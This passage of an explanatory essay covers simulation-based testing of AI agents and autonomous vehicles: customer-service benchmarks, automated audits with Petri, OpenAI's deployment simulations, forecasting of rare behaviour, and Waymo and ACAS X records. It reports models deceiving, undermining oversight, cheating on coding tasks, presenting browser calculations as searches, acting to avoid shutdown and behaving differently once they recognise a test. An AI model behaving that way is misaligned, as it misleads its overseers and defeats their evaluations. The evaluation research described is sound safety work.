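The customer-service benchmark τ-bench, which the company Sierra launched in 2024, works this way for shops and airlines. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added phone support, where the customer also has tools. The simulated phone is a small database with 30 functions, such as switching airplane mode on or off. The agent can read and change the customer's account but cannot see the phone, so it has to ask the customer.

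Suppose a customer abroad has no mobile data. Airplane mode is on, and roaming is off in the account.

| Event | Airplane mode | Roaming | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer reports the problem | on | off | a message that mobile data does not work |
| The agent looks up the account | on | off | account details showing that roaming is off |
| The agent enables roaming | on | on | a confirmation |
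| The agent asks about the phone, and the customer checks it | on | on | a message that airplane mode is on |
| The agent asks for a change, and the customer makes it | off | on | a message that mobile data works |

At the end, a program reads the phone's status and passes the run if the connection works. It does not check the conversation, so an agent that enabled roaming and then said everything was fixed would fail. The simulated customer can also introduce sensor errors. If it wrongly reports that airplane mode is off, the agent may spend the rest of the run looking for a fault in the account.

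Barres and colleagues generated 2,285 tasks by combining such faults, and used 114 of them. A program checked that each task's problem is solved once all the known fixes are in place, and not before. In mid-2025, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the phone tasks. Its success rate was 18 percentage points higher when it controlled the phone directly instead of guiding a customer. This means that many of its failures came from communication rather than diagnosis.

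Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, added a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. The best model at the time, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the banking tasks, and the best result rose to only 40% when testers supplied exactly the right documents. A voice version adds accents, background noise and interruptions. Voice agents succeeded in 31 to 51% of tasks with clean audio and 26 to 38% with realistic audio, while text agents that reason before answering reached about 85%.

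### Simulated customers and real ones

Barres and colleagues had two people check each conversation in a sample for mistakes by the simulated customer. They found mistakes in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of phone-support ones. Mistakes that made the task impossible occurred in 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations, respectively. Even a perfect agent could therefore score only about 87% on the airline tasks with that simulated customer. The phone's functions limit what the customer can do and report, which probably explains the lower error rate in phone support.

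A simulated customer can also follow its instructions perfectly and still be too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

About 29% of the human participants' messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The simulated customers were accommodating, like the rule-based drivers that always make room. They tended to supply order numbers and other details at once, and they politely tried something else when the agent made a mistake. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When the team instructed one model to act more like the people in the study, its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

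In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that tests with simulated customers can both underestimate and overestimate an agent's success with people. They ran a GPT-4o agent five times on each retail task with a simulated customer, then had people play the customer on 18 of the tasks, chosen to vary in difficulty. On tasks where the agent had failed all five times, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five (60%), it succeeded in 39.0%. Part of the first difference may be chance, since an agent that solves a task 30% of the time has a one in six chance of failing five times in a row. Chance is a less likely explanation for the second difference.

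The agent's success rate was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A benchmark with one simulated customer cannot show this difference. But the participants in both studies were playing a role, and customers with their own money at stake might behave differently.

### Wrong checks and lenient graders

Zhou and colleagues also asked their participants whether the agent had succeeded. Participants judged 70.6% of the runs that failed the database check to be successful, and 33% of the runs that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check is right in some of these disagreements, because a participant cannot see the database and may be satisfied with a refund that went to the wrong card. But the check can also fail an agent that solves the problem in a way the task's author did not foresee. After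 outside audits, Sierra corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguities in the older airline, retail and phone tasks, so errors in the benchmark probably caused some of the failures in earlier published scores.

A model that grades the whole trajectory can judge things a database does not record, such as whether the agent lied, but its errors are harder to predict. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 rated conversation quality higher than people did, though it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

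Small grading errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 in 100,000 responses are deceptive, and a grader catches all of them but also flags one in every 1,000 honest responses. It flags about 110 responses, about 100 of them honest, so the estimated rate of deception is about 11 times the true rate. People can remove the false alarms by reading the flagged responses, but they will not find deception that the grader missed.

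### Audits run by another model

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model tests another. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation to create. A model called the auditor then writes the background instructions for the model under test, simulates the user and the tools, and can go back to an earlier point to try a different approach. A third model, the judge, scores the result. The first version had 111 seed instructions, and tests with it on 14 models turned up cases of deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse.

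Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181 seed instructions. Two auditors each run all of them, which gives 362 transcripts for every model tested, and three judges score each transcript.

Petri is a form of falsification in which a language model chooses the disturbances, so the share of transcripts that contain bad behaviour is not a failure rate. Anthropic notes that how relevant a failure is to real use depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise and whether the model would act the same way outside the audit.

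In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how convincing the audits are. A judge model compared an audit transcript with a real one and had to pick the real one. If the two were indistinguishable, it would pick the audit half the time. It picked standard Petri audits 4.6% of the time. This rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real background instructions, tool definitions and code.

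These materials helped much less when the situation was suspicious. In one scenario, the model under test learned that it would be shut down and could prevent it. The judge almost never mistook this audit for real use, even with the real materials. A more detailed scenario raised the rate of such mistakes to 15.0%, and adding the materials raised it to 19.3%. The judge also found real conversations less convincing when they involved harmful requests, so some dangerous situations may look like tests even when they are real.

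### When the agent recognises the test

Unlike a flight controller, a language model may be able to tell from the text it receives that it is being tested. If it then behaves better than it otherwise would, the simulation does not show the policy it follows in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be 0.01%.

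In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured in three ways whether GPT-5.2 recognized tests. A separate copy of the model read each finished trajectory and classified it as real use or a test. Other graders checked the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) or of oversight more generally. In the table, "simulated deployment" means tests that OpenAI built from real conversations.

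| Source of the trajectories | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning discusses oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
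| SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The first column shows that the clues exist, but not whether the model noticed them during the run. The classifier relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The other two columns include only what the model wrote down.

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal signals of six models. At the best layer of each model, it rated a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the classifier may be detecting a difference in format rather than anything like a belief about being tested.

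The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI states that this recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests. But Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on programming tasks as the audits became more realistic. They caution that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested.

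Models also sometimes mistake real use for a test. When Kissane and colleagues gave real harmful requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the models mentioned being tested in about 1% of responses.

Developers have tried to remove clues that reveal a test. Petri 2.0 includes a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and its seed instructions give more concrete background. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in the rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested. They also placed the opportunities to misbehave later and among more routine detail, and some models overlooked them. Part of the fall in drastic, unrequested actions therefore probably does not reflect better behaviour.

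### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to avoid inventing situations at all:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, from users who allow this, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
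4. Grade the responses and count each kind of misbehaviour.

This is close to an open-loop test, because the earlier replies come from the old model and the user never reacts to the new one. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

The team used about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across several releases, its estimates differed from the rates in real use by a median factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the actual rate was 35.2, a difference of a factor of 21.

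Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, rather than to changes in what users asked. They also compared the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the assumption that nothing had changed since the previous model. The simulation was no better than this assumption overall, but it was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour that developers most need to know about, those whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

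Coding agents are harder to test this way because the result of a command depends on files and network services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the team therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only network services.

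Another GPT-5.4-based model then judged which session in each pair was real. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% when the model playing the tools had none of these aids. The team had tuned the simulator against this judge, so a different judge might still find differences.

Outside researchers do not have access to a company's conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

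### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

OpenAI's experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A model that answers a billion messages could still produce such behaviour thousands of times.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast such behaviour from near misses. A model's responses vary, so a query that produces a harmless answer today may produce a harmful one on another attempt. The *elicitation probability* *p* is the chance that a particular query produces the behaviour. The method calculates *p* for every test query and converts it to a score,

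ψ = −log(−log *p*),

which rises with *p*. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log(share of queries with a higher score) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*.

Among *n* queries, the highest score should be near the level that one query in *n* exceeds. Setting the share of queries above that level to 1/*n* gives the forecast ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample grow with its size.

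Suppose, in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 scores above −1.5 and one in 1,000 scores above −1. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then adds 0.5 to the highest score.

| Number of queries | Highest score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.5 | 1% |
| 1,000 | −1.0 | 7% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0 | 37% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, compared with 72% across all their test sizes. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more. About a third were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. The deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times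 larger than the tests, whereas a popular model may receive millions of times more queries than its developers can test.

The forecast assumes that test and real queries come from the same distribution, and that the line stays straight. Even if they do come from the same distribution, a small test can miss a rare kind of query. If one query in 5,000 uses an unusually effective trick, a test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing none, but a million real queries would contain about 200. People may also change their queries once they learn what works on a particular model.

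Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user messages marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They propose training the model itself so that its highest scores follow the line more closely. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret. On the toxic messages, a version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model could learn to lower its scores without becoming safer, so they recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

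Importance sampling is an alternative to extrapolation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal signals to make harmful answers more common, then reweights the results. With 500 samples, it can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 that a given query produces a harmful answer. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer. The estimate does not cover how often people will send that query. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts from a chosen distribution make a model use extreme amounts of computing resources.

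## What simulation showed before real deployments, and what it missed

Simulation has helped regulators and companies decide to put aircraft collision-avoidance systems, robotaxis and driverless trucks into service. Some of these systems now have operating records that can be compared with the earlier tests.

### ACAS X in European airspace

Much of the evidence for using ACAS X in Europe comes from EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022). EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, compared ACAS Xa, the version designed as an alternative to TCAS II, with the TCAS II software already in use. Unlike the adaptive stress tests of the ACAS X prototype, which searched for failures, this study estimated how often failures would happen.

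The team used the European radar-based model to generate encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, or more than 1,000 years of traffic. Without any collision-avoidance system, the encounters produced 3,835 near mid-air collisions. The team then ran the same encounters with each system and calculated a *risk ratio*, the number of near mid-air collisions with the system divided by the number without it.

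| Measure | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio, all encounters | 4.9% | 3.7 to 4.2% |
| Risk ratio, both aircraft carry a system | under 0.2% | under 0.2% |
| Advisories issued in encounters recorded by radar | 1,624 | 638 |
| Very close encounters with no corrective advisory, out of 86 | 2 | 13 |

When pilots followed their advisories, ACAS Xa resulted in about 24% fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS II if the other aircraft broadcast its position, and 16% fewer if it did not. When both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system and one pilot ignored the advisory, the reduction was up to 47%. ACAS Xa issued about 60% fewer advisories than TCAS II in encounters from radar data, but only 45% fewer in encounters generated by a model of everyday traffic.

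The simulations also showed that ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS II between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system. Failures there are so rare that EUROCONTROL simulated 6.6 million encounters to measure the difference, 11 times as many as in any other altitude band. It traced the extra risk to encounters in which one aircraft climbs or descends after the other and ACAS Xa issues a level-off instruction that takes one aircraft across the other's path.

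ACAS Xa also missed one of European planners' highest-priority criteria. It was supposed to issue a corrective advisory in at least 95% of very close encounters, but did so in only 85%. Two expert working groups accepted this in exchange for fewer alerts and a lower collision risk, because the missing advisories made little difference to safety in the simulations. They may well have been right, but they relaxed the criterion after seeing the result.

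EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS Xa and monitoring it in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) agreed that airlines should be allowed to use it. In *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2024), however, EASA declined to make it compulsory because there was insufficient proof that the improvement justified a mandate. According to FlightGlobal, the resulting law lets operators of larger aircraft choose between the two systems. The law took effect in March 2025.

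Monitoring aircraft in service can reveal a serious fault, but it is unlikely to confirm the estimated benefit of ACAS Xa soon. Over the simulated 1,000 years, about 190 near mid-air collisions occurred with TCAS II and about 140 to 160 with ACAS Xa. Even if every aircraft switched to ACAS Xa, European airspace would have only one fewer near mid-air collision every 20 to 40 years.

### What earlier aircraft simulations missed

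In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. Investigators later found a flaw in version 7.0 of TCAS II, a collision avoidance system. When both aircraft were climbing or both were descending, and one did not follow its advisory, the software often failed to reverse the other's advisory in time. Version 7.1, which Europe made compulsory, checks whether pilots are complying.

EUROCONTROL acknowledges that the 2008 European encounter model, published six years after the accident, still did not represent such encounters adequately. A failure rate calculated from it would have given too little weight to a danger that specialists already knew about, so they had to build a separate model that generated only these encounters.

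The tracking software, which works out where the other aircraft is, has had much less testing than the software that chooses the advisory. Engineers validated it with tens of thousands of flight hours of data, often from flight trials. Under the 3/*n* rule, 30,000 hours without a fault would only show that the fault rate was probably below one in 10,000 hours. EUROCONTROL mentions two recent tracking bugs in new TCAS II equipment that had passed careful validation. Finding and correcting them took more than a year.

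Another gap in the simulations was encounters with three or more aircraft. EUROCONTROL ran no European simulations of them because radar had recorded too few to build a reliable model. It relied on American stress tests instead.

### What Waymo simulated before launch

Before removing its test drivers, Waymo used simulation to find out what would have happened if they had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes the procedure for drives around Phoenix:

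1. Take the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the driver took over, together with the recorded sensor data.
2. Run the driving software from that point to see where the car would have gone.
3. Check whether its simulated path overlaps with the recorded position of any other road user.
4. Where other people would have reacted to the car, simulate their behaviour as well.

The starting situations come from real traffic, so nobody has to guess how often they occur. The last step depends on a model of how a typical person drives. Waymo was still developing that model, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). In the same paper, Waymo wrote that neither simulation nor driving alone provides enough information to decide whether a system is ready.

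Waymo also built synthetic scenarios to test whether its cars could avoid collisions. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) criticises simulators that ignore perception errors or replace them with a single correction factor. It also explains that track tests cannot replace simulation because a company could not repeat enough of them for every software release.

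The 2020 results mostly describe 2019 software in one metropolitan area. Today's crash data come from later software in five areas, so they cannot directly confirm or refute those simulations.

### What Waymo's crash data show now

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

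| Crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row represents about 3 crashes, compared with an expected 58. If the benchmark is exact and chance is the only source of error, the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. For the second row, Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

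The improvement varies by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (404 expected), but 88 front-to-rear crashes (169 expected). These counts include crashes that the other driver caused.

Deaths are harder to assess because Waymo groups them with serious injuries, and because its total mileage has only just approached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

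The fleet's growth also makes raw crash counts misleading. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added cars, but the crash rate per million miles fell.

The crash data are strong evidence that Waymo's service is safer than average human driving on the streets it uses, but weaker evidence for its simulations, because the safety record also depends on Waymo's maps, choice of streets and gradual expansion. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars have since had some of their most serious problems.

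### Aurora's safety case and its auditor

Before removing the driver, a company usually gathers its evidence in a safety case. It starts with a broad claim, such as "this truck is acceptably safe on this route", and divides it into narrower claims until it can support each one with evidence.

Suppose a company claims that its truck will stop for a broken-down car in its lane. Simulation can test thousands of combinations of speed, weather and position. Track tests measure the real stopping distance and show whether the simulated brakes are accurate. Road data show how often trucks meet broken-down cars and what those cars look like. If monitoring after launch shows that trucks are stopping later than predicted, the company has to revise the claim or restrict the service.

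Each kind of evidence is used to correct the others. For example, if track tests show that the simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones, the simulated passes no longer support the claim. The company also needs to write down in advance how much disagreement between the kinds of evidence it will accept.

Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, follows this approach. Its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* has chapters on driving proficiently, failing safely, continuous improvement and resilient operation. The company's simulations cover millions of possible scenarios, including some too dangerous to stage on a road, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut*.

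In June 2026, the engineering firm Edge Case announced that it had audited Aurora's safety case over three months. It judged the case "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained". The auditors reviewed the structure of the whole case and chose for themselves which claims to examine in detail. They used guidance from the US road-safety regulator and industry standards such as UL 4600, which covers safety cases for autonomous products.

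Aurora hired the auditor, Edge Case, and Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board of directors. Trucknews' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case* also disclosed the connection. Edge Case states that Urmson does not help choose projects or review or influence its reports. Even so, he helps oversee the firm that judged his company, so a reader who wants independent assurance has reason to ask for the full audit or a second auditor.

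The announcement does not include the number of claims that Edge Case sampled or a list of any weaknesses it found. If Edge Case had picked 30 claims at random and found good evidence for all of them, almost 10% of the claims in the case could still lack such evidence, by the no-failure formula. The announcement also does not include a crash rate or a simulated failure probability, so it does not show whether Aurora's simulations predicted what its trucks later did.

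### School buses and flooded roads

When a car fails in service, testers may never have tried the situation, the simulator may have represented it wrongly, or the specification may have allowed the behaviour. The company may also have known about the failure and accepted the risk.

Recall reports rarely show whether simulation revealed a defect before deployment. Companies write these reports themselves and file them with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo's three reports on school buses, floods and freeway construction describe the defects and the remedies, but not the simulations Waymo ran before releasing the software.

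In September 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped for school buses began driving on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release that changed how the car predicts what other road users will do. The car already had a feature to keep it from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the stopped car as being in the way and moved it off.

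Traffic law requires vehicles to stop for school buses, so the specification presumably covered it. Either Waymo did not test the new release on this situation, or its simulated buses did not trigger the mistake. Rerunning stored school-bus encounters on the old and new versions should catch such a change, but it is unclear from the report whether Waymo did this.

Monitoring detected the problem, though not immediately. The first known case was on 22 September, and every affected car had new software by 17 November, after what Waymo called successful validation. Police had issued 12 citations by then, and there had been no collisions.

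A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator as saying that most of the incidents happened after the remedy date. NHTSA has not yet established whether the original fault remains or the cars are passing buses for another reason.

The flooding recall had a different cause. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Perception had worked well enough to identify the danger, so the fault lay in how the software responded.

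Waymo's first remedy was to keep cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This suggests that it had approved the cars for conditions they could not handle. Two months earlier, the company had presented a flooded cul-de-sac as an example of what its new world model could generate. This does not show that anyone had tested the cars' software in a flood or specified when a car must stop.

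### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's freeway problems are the clearest example of a known failure returning after a fix.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Waymo starts driverless freeway service in California |
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
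| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software, and begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closed construction zone near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass highway police who are slowing traffic in San Francisco |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymo cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files another recall for closed freeway lanes |

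According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the 13 spring incidents may have happened because the car failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

These causes call for different tests. A simulator that gives the planner a perfect list of signs and cones cannot reveal that the real car fails to recognise them. A test can expose the wrong priority only if the same scene contains both a construction zone and another hazard. The report states that the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs, but it leaves both explanations open for the Bay Area.

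The June software was supposed to improve recognition, correct the priorities and slow the car when it might be in a construction zone. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents happened despite these corrections and an earlier restriction. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also suspended freeway service in its other markets, and by 20 November it was still working on a remedy.

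Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the freeway incidents, so a crash rate would not have revealed the problem, even if it had included freeways. The DMV acted because cars kept driving into places where people were working.

### An officer hidden from view, and the Cruise dragging

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A test with an officer who stays visible would not cover this case, because the car has to retain an instruction after losing sight of the officer, or account for the possibility that the instruction may have changed. The news account does not establish whether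 Waymo had tested for this.

In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet, a distance reported in The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*. The accident alone does not show whether Cruise had left the situation untested, modelled it wrongly or omitted it from its specification.

A collision should not always end a simulation. A test that ends at the first impact cannot distinguish a car that stops at once from one that drives on with a person underneath. To cover the second case, a tester has to continue the rollout, model the contact between the car and the person, and add a rule for what the car must do after a crash.

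### What regulators ask for

Aviation regulators accept simulation as direct evidence that a system meets a rule. European law and the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, both require collision-avoidance systems to cope when one aircraft does not respond to its advisory. The US aviation regulator tested ACAS X, one such system, on simulated encounters of this kind, and EUROCONTROL considers those tests legally adequate.

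The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated cars let manufacturers rely on simulation only if they pass the credibility assessment described earlier.

Britain is still writing its safety principles for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the principles must require these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne point out that this is a higher standard than the average driver, who may be tired or distracted. Waymo's comparison with average drivers would therefore not show that its vehicles meet the British standard. A simulated test would also need a definition of careful and competent driving that a program can apply.

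The government has consulted on ten draft principles, which focus on testing before deployment. Clinch and Chamberlayne object that the draft does not expressly address data collection or monitoring. The school-bus and freeway recalls make that look like a serious omission.

In the United States, much of the public evidence comes after launch. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, which can investigate and take corrective action. States can also restrict operation. In early 2024, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo to use freeways in parts of Los Angeles and the Bay Area, citing the company's attention to continuous evaluation and improvement. The commission refused Los Angeles's request for hearings on disputed facts.

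The DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it will reconsider the ban. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* quotes the department as requiring "effective corrective actions". Neither the DMV in its published comments nor Waymo in its recall reports has specified how much of that evidence may come from simulation.

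### How much to rely on simulation

The strongest argument for simulation is that nothing else can provide evidence in time for some decisions. No airline could fly for 1,000 years to compare two collision-avoidance systems. Before any airline passenger in Europe depended on ACAS Xa, simulation had provided an estimate of its overall benefit and revealed an altitude band in which it did worse. A self-driving car company has to test every software release, and in simulation it can rerun thousands of dangerous encounters overnight without endangering anyone.

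The recalls also give a one-sided picture of how well simulation works. The public learns about the faults that got through, but not about those that engineers found in simulation and fixed before release, so recall reports can't show what share of faults simulation catches.

The strongest argument against relying on simulation is that the failures on the road involved familiar hazards. Someone planning tests could have listed school buses, roadworks and flooded roads. After the school-bus incidents and the spring construction-zone incidents, Waymo knew which situations its cars had handled badly and changed the software, but similar incidents followed. If validation cannot reliably confirm that a known problem has been fixed, a very low simulated failure rate for unknown problems deserves little trust.

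Part of this criticism applies to the specification and to Waymo's decisions about where its cars could drive, rather than to the simulator. The school-bus and freeway incidents caused no reported collisions, so a test that counted only collisions might have passed the cars in every case. But a regulator has to judge the whole process, and a better simulator would not have helped if the test never required the car to stay out of a construction zone.

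Companies could provide better evidence by predicting failure rates before each release, including rates for rule violations that cause no crash, and later publishing the predictions beside the actual rates. OpenAI did this for its language models and found errors that an average would have hidden. A robotaxi company that predicted its number of construction-zone entries per million freeway miles could have checked the prediction within months.
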